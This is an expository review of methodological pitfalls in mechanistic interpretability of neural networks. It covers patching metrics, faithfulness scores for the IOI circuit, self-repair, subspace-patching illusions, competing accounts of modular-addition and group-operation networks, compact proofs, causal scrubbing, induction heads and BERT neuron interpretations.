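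The choice of metric also mattered. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the subject for another, the last subject token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by logit difference. When they added noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect under noise and logit difference. Zhang and Nanda also examined Meng and colleagues' practice of restoring several neighbouring MLPs at once. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, this gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as summing the effects of restoring each layer separately. These results narrow the claim that recall is concentrated in middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token, because part of the concentration came from the method.

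On IOI, Zhang and Nanda found a possible reason for the difference between noise and swapping. In normal sentences, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the name movers' attention switches to it. Noise on the second "John" left their attention split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads' original outputs, which recovered the whole logit difference after a swap but only about half after noise. The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information about which name was repeated. With some scores, noise also made one head in the first layer appear to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

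Probability has a different weakness because it can't fall below zero. After a swap, the average probability of the original answer was already 0.03, so patching a head could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important only if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a drop of about 0.027. One of the two negative name movers lowered the probability by only 0.022, so it went undetected. Logit difference, which has no lower limit, detected both. It is also unaffected by heads that merely make every name more likely, because their effects on "Mary" and "John" cancel out.

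Despite these disagreements, every head they detected belonged to the original circuit. The settings differed in how much of the circuit they revealed. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" and scored by probability or logit difference, they detected at most one of the three name movers. When they changed "Mary" and the first "John", almost every method detected all three. A researcher who had tried only one kind of corruption would have reported a smaller circuit. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens and scoring by logit difference where possible. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) also advise using several sets of prompts and reporting how the outcome varies.

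### What a faithfulness score measures

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied how they tested it. No two of the seven earlier patching studies they compared had used the same combination of settings.

One setting is whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node replaces a head's output for everything that reads it, while ablating an edge replaces only what one component receives from another. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the scores were substantially higher. The median was well over 100% when they ablated edges and used the token positions the circuit specifies, the setting closest to the original hypothesis. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly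 than the full model does, so something outside the circuit must normally weaken that preference.

Another setting is the replacement value. Inserting a head's value from one other sentence (resample ablation) gave lower scores than inserting its average over many (mean ablation), though for edges the difference was not statistically significant. Ablating at every token position, rather than distinguishing between positions as the circuit does, also lowered the scores. Some combinations of settings gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name.

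Mean ablation and resampling remove different things. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With mean ablation of the whole model, accuracy fell to about 33%, the same as guessing. With resampling, it fell to 0%, because the inserted activations came from an athlete in a different sport and so pointed to a wrong answer.

Even the order of the arithmetic affected the IOI score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first and then dividing, as Wang and colleagues did, gives

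2.5 / 2.5 = 100%

Dividing first and then averaging gives

(75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%

Miller and colleagues found that dividing first also gave much higher scores on the real data. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. More importantly, the scores of ordinary prompts varied widely, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the mean, and was higher when "John" came before "Mary".

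Some of these choices correspond to different questions about the model. If a researcher sets everything outside the circuit to zero, the circuit has to include whatever determines that a name should come next. Mean ablation preserves that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Miller and colleagues are right that there is no single correct circuit until the researcher decides which of these tasks it should explain. But sample size and the order of averaging don't change the question. They introduce measurement error or differences in how the score is calculated, and reporting only a single figure such as 87% hides this variation.

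The same problem had affected tests of automatic circuit finders, algorithms that search for circuits without human guidance. An earlier study had tested three of them on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known, but none of the three recovered them completely. One disputed edge carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with its value on another input (resampling) therefore changes nothing, while setting it to zero breaks the program. The answer key was based on setting edges to zero, whereas the algorithms used or approximated resampling. When Miller and colleagues corrected the key and adapted two of the algorithms to work with edges, all three recovered the circuits perfectly, which overturned the apparent failure, at least on these toy programs.

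Automatic finders also work from a limited sample of prompts, and a different sample may yield a different circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues) cites a 2025 analysis of this variance in EAP-IG, a finder that uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge. The analysis's title describes interpretability as statistical estimation. For example, suppose a finder keeps every edge whose estimated effect is above 0.05. An edge with a true effect of 0.06 and a standard error of 0.02 would be dropped in about 31% of samples. If a network has many such borderline edges, the finder will produce a somewhat different circuit each time, even with the same method. The wide spread that Miller and colleagues found between prompts makes such errors more likely.

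IOI has also become less useful for testing AI systems that do interpretability research, because an agent that appears to discover the circuit may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's classes of heads and refers to the published work, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers when they removed all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers suggested that this resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

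In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be a necessary cause. They used 1,209 prompts about facts to measure each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let everything after it respond. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of an input they rely on.

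Part of the explanation is that later attention layers contributed more after an ablation. Another part is that MLPs that normally push the top answer down did so less. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the attention layer, the MLP no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. No backup component has taken over, although the result looks like repair. McGrath and colleagues estimate that the two processes together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where their effect was strongest.

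Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads in several families of models, using ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is the remaining 0.3. Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's own contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

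They also found that some of it needs no response from any head or MLP. Just before the output, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that depends on its size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so S falls to a new value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

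For example, if the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling alone offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure only a rough guide. Zeroing a head can shrink the residual stream especially strongly, so part of what researchers called self-repair was a side effect of their ablation method.

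Ablation can therefore understate what a component does in the intact model, and a small effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues apply this caution to earlier ablation studies, such as that of Morcos and colleagues, and note that the more important a component is, the more the model may compensate for its loss. This is less of a problem for circuit discovery. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after partial repair, but borderline heads may be misclassified. They also note that the backup name movers copy names in ordinary text even when the name movers are intact. Their role as backups may be specific to IOI sentences.

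### Patching a single direction

A self-repairing model can hide a real effect. Patching can also create an effect through a route the model doesn't normally use. The risk arises when researchers patch only one direction in a component's activations, hoping to isolate a single feature. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

This replaces the base activation's position along v with the source's and leaves everything else alone.

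A hypothetical component has two coordinates, a and b. The concept appears only in a, which is −1 or 1, while b is always 0. The rest of the model depends only on b, so this component plays no part in the behaviour. The base activation is (−1, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0). Patching a, b or both leaves the behaviour unchanged, because b stays 0 in each case.

Now take v = (1, 1)/√2. The base's position along v is −1/√2 and the source's is 1/√2, a difference of √2. Multiplying this by v gives (1, 1), so the patched activation is

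(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output now changes because the patch has moved b from 0 to 1. The patch used the information in a to write to b, which never happens when the model runs normally. A researcher who saw only the change in output might conclude that the component represents the concept and passes it on.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, call this an interpretability illusion and report a real case in the IOI circuit. The S-inhibition heads mainly send the name movers information about which position to avoid. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. Like most MLPs, it has many directions that don't affect its output. They span at least three quarters of its dimensions, because its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 outputs.

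Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it changes the output as intended. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names and measured how far the logit difference fell. A fall of 100% would remove the model's preference for the right name, and a larger one would reverse it. They then removed the part of each direction that no relevant model component takes as input and patched again.

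| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP, all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Layer 8 MLP, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream after layer 8, all of it | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP results follow the pattern of the two-coordinate example. Patching one direction had a sizeable effect, but removing the unread part eliminated most of it, and patching the whole MLP had no useful effect. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the search can succeed in a layer that has learned nothing.

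They connect the illusion to the editing puzzle that Hase and colleagues had raised by showing that a ROME edit is often close to an intervention along a single direction in an MLP. When they removed the unread part of that direction, the edit's success score fell below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means that the model is certain of the new fact. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact, which would explain why success at a layer is such weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

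### The reply

Two months later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the Stanford group behind DAS, responded with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that such effects occur but object to calling them illusions. They argue that a network's activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next step, so a good representation may include some of those directions.

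Their main example is a toy network from the original paper. An input x produces the hidden values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third. Makelov and colleagues had treated (0, 0, 1), the direction of the third value, as the one that really carries the signal. Removing the part of it that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). If x is 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run, patching the full direction gives an output of 5, but patching the remainder gives only 1.8. The direction that Makelov and colleagues accept would therefore fail the test.

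This result depends on the remainder having a length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. After rescaling to length 1, the remainder gives 5 and the accepted direction passes. The supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, because its remainder points the same way. The test can't separate the two directions in this network with either scaling, so Wu and colleagues are right that it isn't a general definition of an illusion. Their numbers are not the best argument for this, though. The test did separate the MLP from the residual stream in GPT-2.

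Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden coordinates swaps the two directions. They argue that the same rotation would not work in a real model because it would have to mix activations from different components.

The two groups also disagree about whether the MLP result was large enough to need explaining. Wu and colleagues judge a patch by how often it changes the answer, and they regard 4.2% as a null result. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half while the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. But in that example the model is almost undecided to begin with. GPT-2 small typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in the logit difference would reduce that to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually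 share a signal, so one that moves the model halfway to the wrong answer is significant even if it can't change the answer alone.

Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction on each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only insert one particular answer. The objection doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and templates.

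Wu and colleagues re-ran the IOI experiment and got nearly the same figures. Patching changed the answer in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. When they tried DAS on each head in layer 8, no single head could change the answer, and the two S-inhibition heads together did so in less than 20% of cases. They conclude that information about the names' positions is spread over many heads, which would narrow Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit. But a head can contribute to a signal without being able to reverse the answer alone, so these figures don't show that the S-inhibition heads are unimportant.

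Both groups agree that the layer 8 MLP carries little of the position signal in normal use, but they disagree about what a successful patch there shows. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of hidden causal structure. Makelov and colleagues accept that an MLP could contain two representations that normally cancel out, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair. Lin and Liu use the term "pathway exclusivity" for the assumption at stake, which is that a patch doesn't switch on a dormant parallel route. Patching the whole component is a simple way to check this assumption, but a null result could mean either that a route is dormant or that two active routes cancel out.

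## Explanations that turned out to be partial

GPT-2 small is hard to explain partly because nobody knows in advance how it should identify an indirect object. Researchers therefore also train tiny networks on a single mathematical task, where they know the theory and can test every possible input. Several accounts of these networks looked complete but covered only some of the networks or skipped a step, even though a complete explanation should be possible here if it is possible anywhere.

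### Adding on a circle

Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 10 + 5 = 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 in this way, starting again at 0 after 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and began to get the others right only after around 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. In the abstract, they write that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm the network learned.

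The network places each number on a circle and adds angles. On a circle of 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 10 sits at 300° and 5 at 150°. Together they make 450°, which is 90° after a full turn, and 90° is the position of 3. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

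With x = 300° and y = 150°, the first gives 0.5 × (−0.87) − (−0.87) × 0.5 = 0, and the second gives (−0.87) × (−0.87) + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1. The point (0, 1) lies at 90°, so the answer is 3.

The network then scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle of one step. Here 3 scores 1, while its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87. On a circle of 113 numbers the neighbours would score more than 0.998, so a single circle barely separates them from the right answer. The network therefore uses several circles with different step sizes and adds the scores. On a second 12-number circle with steps of 150°, 2 and 4 score −0.87, so each totals 0 over both circles, while 3 totals 2.

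Nanda and colleagues found five such circles in their main network. A sum of five cosine terms explained 95% of the variance in its output scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network clearly worse. Deleting everything else reduced its loss by 70%, presumably because the rest was left over from memorising.

### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and showed that a similar network can solve the task in another way. They trained two transformers on numbers from 0 to 58, one with ordinary attention and one with attention weights fixed so that every token counted equally. The clock has to multiply a cosine of one number by a cosine of the other. Ordinary attention can help with this because a head multiplies what it reads by weights that depend on the input. A network with fixed attention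 can't multiply this way.

Instead, it takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 10 and 5 on the 12-number circle, the midpoint lies at 225° from the centre. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies at 45°, exactly opposite. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint somewhere on this line through the centre, and every other answer has a line of its own. The lines cut the circle into slices, hence the name "pizza". To find the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's direction, since twice 45° and twice 225° both come to 90° once full turns are removed. It can do this without multiplying, because

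|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

and two neurons that turn negative totals into zero can together compute an absolute value.

The pizza has a weakness that the clock lacks. The midpoint is far from the centre for 1 and 2 (0.97 of the radius), close to it for 10 and 5 (0.26), and exactly on it for opposite numbers. The pairs 4 and 10 and 1 and 7 both have their midpoint at the centre, although the first adds up to 2 and the second to 8. The scores therefore contain an extra factor:

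clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues looked for this factor. The score of the right answer depended on the difference between the two numbers in the network with fixed attention, and far less in the ordinary network. They also reduced each network's number vectors to three circles. The ordinary network still got every sum right, while the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 91.4%, and to 32.8% with a single circle. On a single circle, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

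The 75% figure shows how explained variance can mislead. The two formulas share most of their structure, and a short calculation shows that even a perfect pizza network would score about 80% on the clock formula. A researcher who had never thought of the pizza might have accepted 75% as decent support for the clock. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported is too high for a pure pizza network, so their formula does describe the output of their own network.

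The clock algorithm turned out to describe only some of the networks that do modular addition. As Zhong and colleagues left more of the attention free, networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp point, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met the paper's strict criterion for arranging the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which the paper does not explain.

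### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each neuron responds to a set of numbers that includes the answer, and the answer is where the sets overlap. These sets only approximate groups of numbers that share a remainder, because a prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors to divide by. The theory predicts that the number of circles needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and counts from trained networks closely fitted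 a logarithmic curve.

This account is compatible with both earlier ones because it does not specify the low-level steps. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures.

In December 2025, largely the same group made the stronger claim, in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), that the two kinds of network hardly differ even in their details. They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, a clock and a pizza, and examined the inputs to the MLP's neurons one frequency at a time. If attention had already added the angles, these inputs would depend only on the sum a + b and would form a circle. In both networks they formed a filled disc, the shape that midpoints make, and two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance.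 The researchers found similar results in hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

This is good evidence against the idea that attention finishes adding the angles before the MLP starts. It counts less against Nanda and colleagues' account, in which attention and the MLP do the work together. McCracken and colleagues also dispute that account's description of the first-layer neurons, however. The differences in output that Zhong and colleagues measured still need an explanation. Two networks can start from the same disc and process it differently, so whether they run the same algorithm depends on how much detail "algorithm" is meant to cover.

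Differences in input format may explain why a recent result seems to conflict with these findings. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add with many different learning rules. Every rule that led to grokking produced the circular algorithm of Nanda and colleagues, and none produced the pizza algorithm. Their networks received the two numbers side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had found that networks built this way form a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc.

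The number of neurons carrying out the algorithm did vary between learning rules. Standard training used the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer, by a measure based on the neurons' outgoing weights. When Sager and colleagues gave every neuron a learning signal of equal size, the figure rose to 254, while accuracy on new sums fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%. A correct account of the algorithm therefore doesn't determine which neurons carry it out, or how many.

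### Two explanations of one network

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule that combines two elements of a set into a third. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied a harder example, combining the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. Their network has one hidden layer. It takes two rearrangements, a and b, and must output ab, the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying both.

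They proposed that the network generalises the clock by using matrices in place of angles. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to every rearrangement a in such a way that

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

Such an assignment is called a representation. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹. If c is the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

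To test this, Chughtai and colleagues measured how much of the network the matrix entries could account for. Two representations together explained nearly all the variance in the network's input weights and 84.8% of the variance in its output scores. One records only whether a rearrangement is even or odd, and the other uses 4 × 4 matrices. Removing the 4 × 4 version of ρ(ab) from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. The evidence for the multiplication itself was weaker. In the neurons that handled the 4 × 4 matrices, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11% of the variance, and the researchers did not work out how these neurons would multiply two matrices.

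Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the set-up exactly and concluded that the network doesn't multiply matrices, apart from the simple even-or-odd case. They describe a much more concrete procedure. One neuron might check whether the two rearrangements together move an object from place 1 to place 5, which happens if the first moves it to some place k and the second moves whatever is in place k to place 5. Suppose the first rearrangement gives the neuron 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether it moves the object to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second gives it the negative of the number for the place from which it fills place 5. If the object goes from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 5, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. If the second rearrangement fills place 5 from place 4 instead, the total is 2 + 2 = 4, and the neuron's output counts against every answer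 that moves place 1 to place 5. Negative totals become zero, so a partner neuron with reversed signs detects those cases. With 25 such checks, one for each combination of start and destination, the network can identify any rearrangement.

All the rearrangements that move place 1 to the same destination form a coset. If Stander and colleagues are right, a neuron should respond identically to every member of a coset, so they measured how much each neuron's response varied within cosets, relative to its overall variation. Across 228 networks, some of which rearranged six objects, this ratio was below 1 for over 99.2% of neurons and below a millionth for the vast majority.

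They also intervened on the model by reversing the sign of the numbers from one rearrangement, which reduced accuracy to zero. Reversing the sign for both rearrangements left accuracy at 100%, because the totals still cancelled in the right cases. Replacing the neurons' activation function with an absolute value, which lets one neuron respond to both positive and negative totals, lowered the loss. They argued that the matrix account does not predict this last result.

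### Why both scores were high

Both groups had a measurement that strongly supported their own explanation, and both measurements were correct. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found the structure responsible. For the 4 × 4 representation there are five evenly spaced vectors, one for each object, and multiplying them by any of the matrices only changes their order. A neuron's response to a rearrangement x is

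b · ρ(x)a

where b is one of the five vectors and a is a fixed vector. This is a weighted sum of matrix entries, which is what Chughtai and colleagues had measured. It also depends only on which of the five vectors b turns into, so it is the same for every member of a coset, which is what Stander and colleagues had measured.

One measurement tested whether matrix entries could account for a neuron, and the other tested whether the neuron was constant within cosets. A neuron can satisfy both, so a high score on either was no evidence against the other explanation. Wu and colleagues show that a response with both properties must have the form they describe, although neither property is enough alone. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not describe, and got results in the same direction. Those interventions could have refuted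 the coset account, but results consistent with it supported it only weakly.

The first account also treated the multiplication as a black box, and the second didn't explain why the network would choose numbers that cancel in the right cases and are clearly different from zero in the others. The combined account explains more of both. It also solves a puzzle from the first paper, in which Chughtai and colleagues noticed that networks learn one 4 × 4 representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest suitable set for the more common representation has 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons, one for each pair, while the smallest set for the other has 10 vectors and needs 100 neurons.

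Lan and colleagues open their case for auditing interpretability research with this dispute. They note that both papers had passed peer review, and they blame inconsistent methods. Shared standards would have helped only if they had included a test for which the two explanations predicted different results. Measuring the same networks more carefully with either score would have left both sides as confident as before.

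### Proofs as a test of understanding

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that a partial explanation would fail. They used compact proofs, which Gross and colleagues had introduced in 2024 with a network that picks the largest of four numbers. The obvious way to prove that a network is accurate is to run it on every input, which for Wu and colleagues' network meant 14,400 pairs. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove its accuracy with less computation, and the amount saved is a measure of their understanding.

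The proof begins by building an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, a program then calculates the margin by which the right answer beats the best wrong one in the idealised network, and a limit on how far the real network could depart from the idealised one. If the margin is 5 and the limit is 3, the real network must be right. If the limit is 7, the proof fails for that input, though the network may well answer correctly. The share of inputs that pass is a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The explanation saves a lot of work here because it implies that the idealised network treats all inputs alike, so running it once is enough.

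They tried this on 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects.

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Cosets alone | 0% | not given |

The average of 50.4% covers very different results for individual networks. The combined account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for roughly half. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of these networks did not match the account, for instance because they lacked neurons for some of the 25 pairs. The account reconciled two partial explanations but is itself partial, and Wu and colleagues say that they understand only about half of their networks.

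A failed proof is harder to interpret than a successful one. The coset account is partly true, but its guarantee was zero on every network because the program has to use the worst case for everything the account doesn't specify. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary.

Writing a proof also exposes steps that an explanation has skipped. In another 2024 paper, Yip and colleagues studied modular addition again and worked out that the neurons together approximate an integral, much as adding up thin strips approximates the area under a curve. They used this to bound the network's error.

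### Causal scrubbing

Such proofs are impractical in larger networks, but researchers can test an explanation on a sample of inputs. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a systematic way to do this. An explanation of a network implies that certain activations are interchangeable. Causal scrubbing makes all of these swaps at once and measures how much of the network's performance remains. The share recovered is like the "loss recovered" score for SAEs, except that 0% corresponds to guessing instead of zeroed activations. If guessing gives a loss of 0.7, the network has a loss of 0.1 and the swaps raise it to 0.25, the explanation recovers (0.7 − 0.25) / (0.7 − 0.1) = 75%.

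One of the test cases was a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string needs equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but they must also be in a valid order. The string "())(" has two of each but is unbalanced, because it closes a bracket that was never opened. Suppose that, according to an explanation, one component encodes only whether the counts are equal. Then swapping its activations on "())(" and "(())" shouldn't change the network's output, since the counts are equal in both. If the output does change, the component also encodes something else.

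The faithfulness scores of the IOI circuit test only whether the right components are in the circuit. Causal scrubbing is considerably stricter because it also tests each component's supposed role. But its measure, the share recovered, does not account for the explanation's simplicity. An explanation in which every detail of every activation matters permits no swaps, so it recovers 100%. Wu and colleagues criticize interventions in general for the same reason, which is partly why they measure the length of a proof as well as the accuracy it guarantees.

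### Induction heads

Chan and colleagues' other test case was induction, the subject of the best-known account of this kind in language models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. If "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a text, the head helps the model continue a later "Mrs" with "Dursley". In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic suggested that such heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to use what is in its prompt. They showed that induction heads appear during a short phase of training in which in-context learning also improves sharply. Ablations gave them causal evidence for small models without MLPs, but they made clear that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

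In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with a rival explanation, function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", an induction head has nothing useful to copy, because "big" hasn't occurred before. A function-vector head could pass on something like "give the opposite". Across twelve language models, ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy on tasks with a few examples much more than ablating induction heads did, especially in the larger models.

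The two papers measured different things, though both called them in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Copying helps a great deal with this because long texts repeat names and phrases, but learning a task from a few examples often requires more than copying. The later result therefore narrows the claim about in-context learning without changing the description of what induction heads do. The earlier account may also be right about how the ability develops, since Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training.

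### Stating how much an explanation covers

Researchers studying addition in language models can also mistake one part of a mechanism for the whole. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, which answers "What month is six months after August?" with the same machinery it uses for ordinary sums: several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle of period 10 can supply the last digit of 8 + 6, but not whether the sum is 4, 14 or 24. A researcher who found only that circle might have reported a real but partial finding as "the addition circuit". The paper objects to this use of "the" because it suggests one self-contained mechanism where several parts interact.

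In 2025, Anthropic's researchers published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the work on rhyme planning. An attribution graph traces which features influenced which others as the model answered a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases were successes. The figure is rough, since the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. But it gives readers an estimate of how often the method fails to produce an explanation, which the early papers on toy networks did not.

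## The same claim on other inputs, models and training runs

An explanation may hold for every prompt its discoverers tried and still fail on others. Researchers can test how widely it holds by keeping the method and changing the text, the model or the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights.

### One neuron in four collections of text

A common way to interpret a neuron is to read the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for neurons in BERT's last layer. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the sentences that most activated the same neuron were about events and began with a date. In a sample of online novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

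Like neuron 221, other neurons had different patterns in different text collections, with an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron across four collections. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had been chosen by a neuron's activation or at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the randomly chosen sets. Sets chosen using random directions in BERT's activations had patterns just as often as the neurons' sets (82%), so the patterns were no evidence that neurons are more meaningful than other directions.

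BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences differ between collections. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

This overturns the claim that neuron 221 detects questions about songs, but BERT's neurons do carry some meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted the words in each group. For about 1.6% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common as activation rose in all four collections, or steadily rarer in all four. If the groups were in random order, this would happen for about one pair in 100 million. These trends are hard to see in ten sentences.

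Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. In response, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reports that the top texts for its neurons came from at least two parts of a large mixed collection. Two is better than one, but revealing all the apparent meanings of neuron 221 would have taken more than two.

### Simplified models that stop matching

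Researchers often simplify a network before they interpret it, for instance by keeping only the directions along which its activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) checked whether the simplified version still behaves like the original on new kinds of input.

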